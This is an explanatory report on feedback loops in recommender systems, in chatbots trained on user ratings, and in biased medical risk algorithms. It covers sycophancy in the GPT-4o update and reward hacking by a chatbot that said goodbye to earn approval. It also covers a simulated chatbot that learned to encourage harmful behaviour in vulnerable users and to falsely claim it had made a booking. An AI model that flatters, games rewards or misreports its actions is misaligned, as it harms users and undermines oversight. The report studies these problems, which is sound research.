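Exploration works less well if recommendations change people's tastes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interest in an item usually rises a little after each click and falls a little each time they ignore it. If the user clicks an item 73% of the time, their interest rises more often than it falls, which makes further clicks more likely and raises their interest again. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, interest in any item shown indefinitely will drift to an extreme.

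The simulated system had 100 items and showed five at a time. Every recommender except a purely random one soon narrowed both its choices and the user's strongest interests to about five items. Random recommendations also pushed interests to extremes, but much more slowly. Adding a little randomness to a system that knew the user's interests perfectly sped up the narrowing, because it helped the system find the most habit-forming items. Larger amounts of randomness slowed the narrowing.

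The best remedy in the simulations was to combine continuous exploration with a steadily growing supply of new items, so that no item had to appear repeatedly. A system that always showed unseen items first nearly stopped the drift, even when growth in the supply kept slowing. The system with perfect information about the user's interests kept showing the same top-ranked items however fast new ones arrived.

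All this depends on the assumed link between clicks and tastes. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) provides some evidence from a controlled experiment with people, in which rankings that combined personalisation with a reward for engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content.

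### Experiments on real social media feeds

The closest field evidence for a loop through users' choices comes from X, formerly Twitter. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that ran for about seven weeks in summer 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the platform's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The algorithmic feed showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed.

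Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who kept the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts in the switched users' chronological feeds was then 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%. The algorithm does not select posts for that feed, so the difference came from whom the users chose to follow. Their views on policy and current events also became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations.

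Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably in part because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, also found no political effect. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The result on followed accounts comes from only 556 people, and the result on feed content comes from even fewer.

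Two other experiments used browser extensions to rearrange feeds without the platforms' cooperation. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. The extension moved such posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranking methods that favoured constructive posts, posts with appeal across party lines, or reliable news. The table compares the three experiments and shows feelings towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

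| | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,256 | 9,386 | 4,965 |
| Platforms | X | Facebook, Reddit, X | X |
| Length | 10 days, the last 7 with altered feeds | 6 months | About 7 weeks |
| Feelings between parties | Other party: 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 colder with more | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller | No significant change |
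| Use of the platform | No significant change | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.2, X +0.32 | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations when the algorithm was switched on |

Piccardi and colleagues' result is easier to interpret, because moving the same kind of post in opposite directions had opposite effects. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey after the experiment. The 95% confidence interval for the warming is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be very small.

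Stray and colleagues' experiment ran far longer, but its effect on their combined index of polarisation was only 0.027 standard deviations. They found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. They tested ten main outcomes, and one of ten can easily pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. But the estimates for all five ranking methods were in the same direction as Piccardi and colleagues' result.

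Both extensions changed the feeds of scattered volunteers on desktop computers, while the platforms kept learning from everyone else. The experiments therefore measure how a changed feed affects its reader, but not how that effect builds up over repeated retraining. Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform changed its ranking for all users, because people would share less divisive material and popular accounts would adapt what they post.

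Whether a company would agree to that depends partly on how the new rankings change use. Time on X rose under them, so a platform can make its feed less divisive without losing its audience. But participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly under the methods that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. On X, a company that measured only time spent would have missed that some people may have liked the new feed less.

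## Feedback loops when chatbots learn from users' ratings

Chatbot users can rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings look more informative than a click on a recommended video, which shows only that somebody chose it. Training the next version on the ratings creates a feedback loop that favours the kinds of reply people approve of.

The feedback loop does harm when users approve of replies that don't serve them. Its best-known result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Users differ in how much they reward flattery and how much it hurts them, so the harm can be very unequal even if the average user is satisfied.

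### From ratings to a reward signal

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then turns this base model into an assistant through post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's two main post-training steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good replies written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users, and their weights shape how the model behaves.

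Users rate only a tiny share of replies, so the developer usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating a reply would get. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for its chatbot. Users could mark a reply with a heart, and about 0.1% of replies received one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight predicted hearts had in training. They randomly assigned users to the versions and tested each version on at least a million prompts.

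| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, but the helpfulness score, which came from a reward model trained on the judgements of paid annotators, fell by 16%. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The version with the highest weight sometimes kept saying goodbye to users who had not finished. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

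Han and colleagues also found that the heart model gave low scores to some justified refusals and poorly distinguished accurate replies from inaccurate ones. They had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active the following week. That is evidence that hearts predict use of the product, but more use doesn't necessarily benefit the user.

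### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used a similar signal in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the episode in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and compared those in an A/B test with different groups of users. The winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day.

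Before release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH in conversation and said that it felt off, was too eager to keep people talking and praised them extravagantly. OpenAI confirmed that some expert testers had misgivings but said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told the journalists that the team had set up a chat channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. By both accounts, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its written principles for the model discouraged it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI decided to release HH after good offline results and a successful A/B test, despite the testers' impressions.

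The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. According to OpenAI, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation), which required no retraining. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

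That previous version, GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most obvious flattery but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of it.

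OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some versions on volunteers first, and announce small updates and their known limitations. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

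### What caused the flattery

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes involved memory and fresher data, and OpenAI said that each had looked beneficial on its own and may have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that staff traced the sycophancy to the weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

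Neither account compares otherwise identical versions trained with and without the ratings, which would settle the matter. Since GG was already too flattering, the signal added in April probably wasn't the only cause. Meta's test is closer to that comparison, and it supports part of OpenAI's explanation. Increasing the weight on users' approval made the replies more cheerful and less helpful. But Han and colleagues did not measure whether their model agreed with false beliefs or endorsed bad decisions.

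OpenAI's commercial incentive outlasted the episode. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, a less validating model. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company that removes ratings from training can therefore reintroduce the same pressure if it chooses which models to keep based on how many people return.

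### How optimisation amplifies a mild preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its usual form, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores that reproduce their choices:

chance of preferring reply 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of reply 1 − score of reply 2))

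If people prefer one reply 55% of the time, its score is about 0.2 higher. Reinforcement learning then shifts the model towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Write k for the strength of this optimisation. In the ideal case, each reply's share after training is proportional to

share before training × e^(k × score)

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct the user. Before training, it agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. The table shows how often it agrees after training.

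| How often raters prefer the agreeing reply | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| 55% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 70% | 37% | 95% | 99.9% |

Raters who only slightly prefer agreement can produce a model that agrees with users most of the time, and a slight preference for correction nearly eliminates agreement. The model shifts toward the responses raters prefer, by an amount that depends on how strongly it is optimised.

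With many possible replies and weak optimisation, agreement increases when agreeing replies have a higher average score than correcting ones. Under stronger optimisation, it increases when agreeing replies have a higher average of e^(k × score), where k is the strength of optimisation, so the highest scores matter more. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and one in ten scores 3. Agreeing replies have the lower average score, 0.3, and very weak training slightly reduces agreement. At k = 1, agreement rises from 20% to 31% because training favours the few flattering replies that people rate very highly. A developer who checks only average scores would wrongly expect agreement to fall.

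Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Preference training can therefore also make a model more likely to correct users, and the overall effect depends on the mix of questions.

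Even if OpenAI had kept every rating out of training, releasing whichever of several versions users liked best would still have favoured a flattering one, provided that flattery made a version more popular.

Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

(1/k) × log(average of e^(k × score) for agreeing replies / the same average for correcting replies)

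or zero if that number is negative. In the two-reply example with raters at 55%, the penalty is 0.2, which cancels the agreeing reply's advantage and keeps agreement at 20% for any k. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible. They did not train a model with it, although they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

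The penalty requires a reliable way to detect both that the user is wrong and that the reply agrees. This is feasible for trivia but much harder when a user gives a one-sided account of a family quarrel. The penalty also only prevents this stage of training from worsening the problem, so a model that already agreed too often will continue to do so.

### Why people approve of replies that don't help them

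The gap between how highly users rate a response and how much it benefits them is clearest in requests for personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged that the poster behaved badly. The researchers tested these models in 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

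They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic chatbot considered themselves more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same study, participants in that experiment also rated the sycophantic version's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

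A thumbs-up would have recorded participants' rating of quality but not the effect on the conflict. Participants could not easily have noticed the problem, because they had described the conflict from their own side and the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's perspective. They called it fair and objective about as often as other participants said the same of the critical one. In the experiments with written scenarios, neither a more neutral tone nor a statement that the advice came from an AI significantly weakened the effect on people's judgement.

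The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The critical chatbot's harshness may explain some of the difference, and a balanced adviser might have been as popular as the flattering one. The participants also reported what they intended to do, and the researchers did not check whether they apologised.

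Preference data from other settings suggest that how much people favor agreement depends heavily on who they are and what they are rating. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot replies. For each dataset, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which people chose the less agreeable reply from the share in which they chose the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

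For false claims about morals or relationships, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public on an open website, while Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries to represent diverse values. The contrast fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Thumbs-up buttons collect ratings from that same person. But the datasets also differ in their questions and models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of who rates.

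### Which stages of training produce sycophancy

If users' ratings were the only cause, sycophancy should appear only after training on preferences. In October 2026, Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 versions of open models from five families, from base model to release. They asked multiple-choice questions and applied two kinds of pressure, which produced different results.

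When a prompt contained a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B", even the base models shifted towards it, and they shifted further when it came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons between kinds of suggestion, across five pairs of base and released models and four datasets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the direction was the same before and after post-training. This kind of deference therefore comes from the original training on text. Released models changed their answers less often than base models, but mainly because they held their original answers more firmly. Someone who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that the models had become better at weighing suggestions.

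In the other kind of pressure, the user responded to the model's answer by saying they didn't think it was right and asking whether the model was sure. Base models mostly kept a correct answer. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had little confidence in, and between 6% and 52% of those they had the most confidence in. Models in the Tülu 3 family backed down most after supervised fine-tuning, and training on preferences then reduced this tendency. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at every stage of training. Imitating sample conversations can therefore be enough to teach a model to back down, even before human preferences are used as a reward.

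In Yao and colleagues' main tests, models with seven or eight billion parameters answered with a single letter and no reasoning. Backing down on a quiz question is also different from telling someone they are a genius. The results contradict the claim that sycophancy always starts with ratings, but they are compatible with OpenAI's explanation that a new signal in the April update made an existing tendency worse.

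Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily reduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views, although nobody had asked for that. For each of 20 values, the researchers then trained one small Llama model on rules favouring the value and another on rules favouring its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first group and 36.9% in the second, and it was higher in the first group for all 20 values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results. The experiment shows that a well-meant scoring rule can reward flattery, but it does not measure how often that happens in commercial training.

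### Targeting the users who reward harmful replies

A model can also learn to treat different users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the whole feedback loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A chatbot based on Llama 3 talked to simulated users, whose reactions came from other language models, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on its positive and negative ratings.

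In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation such as taking drugs, and vulnerable users gave better ratings if it encouraged them. The researchers made only 2% of users vulnerable in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from how they described themselves and encouraged the harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held in a version without those hints.

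Training on users' ratings favors a chatbot that gives each user the kind of response they will approve of. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, 980 users approve only of responsible advice and 20 vulnerable users approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that always gives responsible advice earns 980 thumbs-up, one that always gives encouragement earns 20, and one that tells the two groups apart and responds accordingly earns all 1,000. The resulting harm is hard to see in averages, and someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. A fairness check by age, gender or nationality would also miss the pattern unless vulnerable users were concentrated in one of those groups.

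The researchers tried two main remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests.
- They had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere.

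The filter also had a side effect when the chatbot had to book travel and the booking tool failed. Without it, the chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking. With the filter, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, which a reviewer would find harder to recognise as a fault. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, even when every simulated user was vulnerable. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored the same on these tests as before training.

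No real people took part, and the researchers chose how the vulnerable users would react. They admit that some of these reactions are unrealistic for users in general, but argue that it would be enough for a small minority to react this way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Those cases show that some users are far more vulnerable than others, but they don't show that training on ratings had taught the model to single those users out.

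### Memory and personalisation

Chatbots can also adapt to a person without retraining. Many have a memory feature that builds a short profile of the user from earlier conversations and adds it to later prompts. The profile shapes the replies, and the replies influence what the user says next, which can shape the profile in turn. In May 2025 OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but reported no evidence of a broad effect.

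Later research found one in several models. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal dilemmas in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest any fault. The table shows the sycophancy rate without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, when the model also received a student's conversations or a profile distilled from them.

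| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it was drawn from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. If so, developers could reduce the effect by rewording the instruction, without removing the memory feature.

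Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 prompts from invented users. They measured how often the models agreed inappropriately, and did not penalise agreement with correct claims. Placing a matching profile directly before the question raised this rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made almost no difference, and a long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement, so prompt length did not cause the increase.

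Differences between users had a larger effect than the profile. Without personalisation, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of prompts from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from users who seemed open to it.

Both studies gave the models a fixed history and examined a single reply, so they measured one turn of the loop, not how it grows over months. There is less evidence on longer exchanges. *Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions associated with AI, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue longer after a chatbot endorsed a user's delusion. Endorsement may keep people talking, or people with stronger delusions may both talk more and receive more endorsement.

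Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in their tests that a profile had less influence when a long conversation separated it from the question. They suggest that developers summarise profiles differently, or leave them out when a question calls for correction. Leaving them out would require the chatbot to recognise such questions before it answers, which is difficult when the only account of the facts comes from the user.

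## Changes made before release: targets, consultation and trials

Teams rarely have data on what they want to predict, such as how much medical help somebody needs, so they choose a recorded outcome as the model's target instead. If the target reflects the real need less accurately in one group than in another, a model can predict the target equally well for both groups and still treat them unequally.

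### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use algorithms to find candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one. Optum sells it, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. The study's data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider the others above the 55th percentile.

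The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year about equally well for Black and white patients, so a fairness check on cost would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs that year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

But at the cutoff for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure than white patients with the same score.

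The reason was that equally ill Black patients received less care. For the same number of chronic conditions, their care cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and childcare, and to mistrust and discrimination in medicine. Suppose each condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year in one group and $1,600 in another, and a programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. Even if every prediction is exactly right, a patient in the first group gets in with four conditions and a patient in the second needs five, so improving the model's accuracy at predicting cost would not help.

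### What changed when the target was replaced

Obermeyer and colleagues used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in their targets. They tested the models on patients left out of training. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital admissions.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
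|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending. The lower share of spending is a drawback only if the programme exists to save money.

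The best-known estimate from Obermeyer and colleagues' study is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The swaps relied on patients' actual illnesses in the year the algorithm was trying to predict, and that information isn't available when the prediction is made. The lower figure of 26.7% is therefore a more realistic guide to what a new target could achieve.

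The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

All these improvements are recalculations of past data. The study's evidence from actual care concerns the old algorithm, and there doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each score level, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted illness at each level. These figures bear on Optum's defence. In a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, the company called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", saying that cost was only one of many elements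 in the selection and that the doctor's expertise mattered most.

Selecting patients more fairly can improve their health only if the programme works. *Intensive Care Management of a Complex Medicaid Population* (2022) reports a randomised trial of a similar programme for people on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes. Monthly spending per patient grew by $1,933 less than in the control group. Patients also had 17% fewer emergency visits and 34% fewer hospital admissions, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

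### Targets since 2019

Obermeyer told a US Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024) that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. Obermeyer wanted public insurance programmes to use their power as buyers, and argued that developers should not be able to claim that an algorithm predicts "health needs" when it predicts cost.

California's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) has built an alternative to cost models for its Medicaid programme. DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025) describes ten models, five for adults and five for children. They predict adverse events in physical and behavioural health, underuse of either kind of care, and social risk. The models of underuse address the problem Obermeyer and colleagues found, because a cost model treats low spending on people who seldom see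 a doctor as a sign of good health. In tests on past data, about 57% of the adults rated high-risk went on to have one of the predicted outcomes, and the rating identified 23% of all adults who did. When DHCS published the document in July 2025, it had not yet decided how health plans would use the scores, so there was no evidence about their effect on patients.

Predicting hospitalisation instead of cost does not guarantee equal treatment. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and Crase tested a hospitalisation model on 114,311 people at an academic medical centre. Compared with its predictions for white patients, the model underestimated risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian American patients, among others. It also underestimated risk for people from disadvantaged areas.

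A team can test a target with fairly little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that used 1,024 patient records to identify the least biased of the three targets that Obermeyer and colleagues had compared. However, the team must already have recorded a better target to compare with the biased one.

Most evidence on correcting medical algorithms also comes from comparing models or simulating effects. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023) reviewed 44 studies of ways to reduce racial bias, of which 26 used these methods and only one was a randomised trial. The trial tested a formula for dosing the blood thinner warfarin that included genetic information. It did no better overall than the usual formula and worked less well for Black patients.

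The review also found that the same correction can help patients in one decision and harm them in another. Removing race from the standard estimate of kidney function could make more Black patients eligible for a transplant, but could also reduce their doses of common drugs and exclude some of them from cancer trials. A team therefore needs to know every decision that depends on a score before changing it.

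### Hazard analysis

Cost seemed a reasonable target to the people who chose it. Safety engineers have methods for finding such mistakes on paper. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked whether two of these methods would suit machine learning.

In the first, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team goes through a system part by part and lists the ways each function could fail, with their effects and causes. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. At the bank from the first section, wrongly flagging creditworthy applicants from a small group might score 7 × 5 × 8, or 280. An outage that everyone notices at once might score 5 × 3 × 1, or 15. The team then ranks the failures by score and recommends an action for each. The scores are judgements, though,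 and the analysis covers only failures the team has thought of.

The second method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), helps a team find harm caused by interactions between parts that each work as intended. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, such as a creditworthy person being unable to borrow. It then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information they receive in return. For each action, the team asks what would happen if someone took it wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. At the bank, loan officers control refusals and receive repayment records. The diagram would reveal the selective labels problem, because the officers receive no information about refused applicants.

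Rismani and colleagues credit safety engineering with significantly reducing accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. Their evidence for machine learning comes from interviews in which 30 practitioners at six companies gave their first reactions to the two methods. The researchers concluded that the methods could give risk assessment a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. They did not test whether teams that used the methods released less harmful systems.

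### Impact assessments and checklists

In an impact assessment, a team describes a system's purpose, the people it could affect, the possible harms and the planned safeguards. This gives reviewers a document they can challenge. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) cites many templates, including one from Microsoft for reviews before release.

A checklist is quicker to use and consists of fixed questions. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. That question could have exposed the problem with cost as a proxy, but the checklist uses the care-management case as its example, so its writers already knew the answer. Checklists are good at passing on lessons from known failures but probably much worse at revealing new ones.

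Galinkin proposes a broader design review, borrowed from information security. Its questions include how the team would notice a distribution shift, whether the logs would let the team trace a reported fault, and which actions follow automatically from a prediction. The answers can lead to software changes as well as a list of risks. For example, if nobody can trace a complaint to the model's output, the team can add logging before release.

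There is little evidence that any of these procedures reduces harm. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) covers 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools, including checklists, workshop guides and software for fairness testing. Most evaluations focused on whether people found a tool easy to use. Only four publications directly discussed whether a tool was effective, and two of those studied its "initial effectiveness" in workshops or a classroom. Many evaluations used public datasets, and some recruited computer science students or staff of the researchers' own company.

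Ease of use can conflict with a tool's purpose. Berman and colleagues point out that many of these tools are meant to interrupt the usual way of working, but their designers often try to fit them into it. They also cite research which found that companies can use impact assessments to further their own interests. Their search ended in 2022, so newer studies may be better. To test whether an assessment has an effect, a company could introduce it in randomly chosen teams first, then compare them with the other teams on which projects they changed or cancelled and, later, which systems caused complaints. Counting the issues each team listed would not be enough, because a team can list issues without fixing them.

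### Consultation with affected people

Consultation can raise facts and objections that a project team has missed. Patients could have told Optum's designers why a seriously ill person might rarely see a doctor. People outside the team can also question a system's purpose, which developers working to a deadline have little reason to do.

The effect of consultation depends on who can act on what people say. Amsterdam's welfare recipients' council persuaded the city to drop age from its fraud model but could not stop the project. A published list of the groups an organisation met does not show whether the meetings changed anything. A record of each objection, the organisation's answer and any resulting change would be more informative. Even a changed design does not guarantee fair results, since Amsterdam's pilot still produced unequal errors after the city removed age from the model.

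### Silent runs

In a silent run, a model scores real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on the scores. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) recommends silent runs for medical AI to measure local performance, choose thresholds and test whether the software fits the working routine, all without affecting patients.

A silent run can reveal distribution shift and a badly chosen threshold. Before investigating anyone, Amsterdam could have counted how many new applications its model flagged. A silent run is also a team's last chance to compare predictions with outcomes that the model has not influenced.

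However, a silent run cannot show how staff would respond to the scores or how applicants would adapt. It also inherits the selective labels problem from the existing process.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review of silent trials, which found that researchers differ hugely in how they run them and what they measure. Saying that a tool passed a silent trial therefore means little without the details, including whether anyone compared results between groups.

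### Opt-in tests and A/B tests

Opt-in tests expose a system only to people who have agreed to try it. Volunteers can describe problems a team may not have thought to measure, such as confusing instructions or an unpleasant tone. But they may differ from other users in the very respect the team needs to measure. A test of Airbnb's pricing tool on volunteers would have shown that it benefited Black hosts, but not that they were less likely to adopt it.

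An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce must come from the version. It is the best of these tests for measuring a quick effect on a large population, but it is much weaker for small groups. Suppose a company gives each of two versions to 100,000 people, 2% of whom belong to a vulnerable group. The old version harms 1% of all its users, while the new one harms 2% of the vulnerable group and 1% of everyone else.

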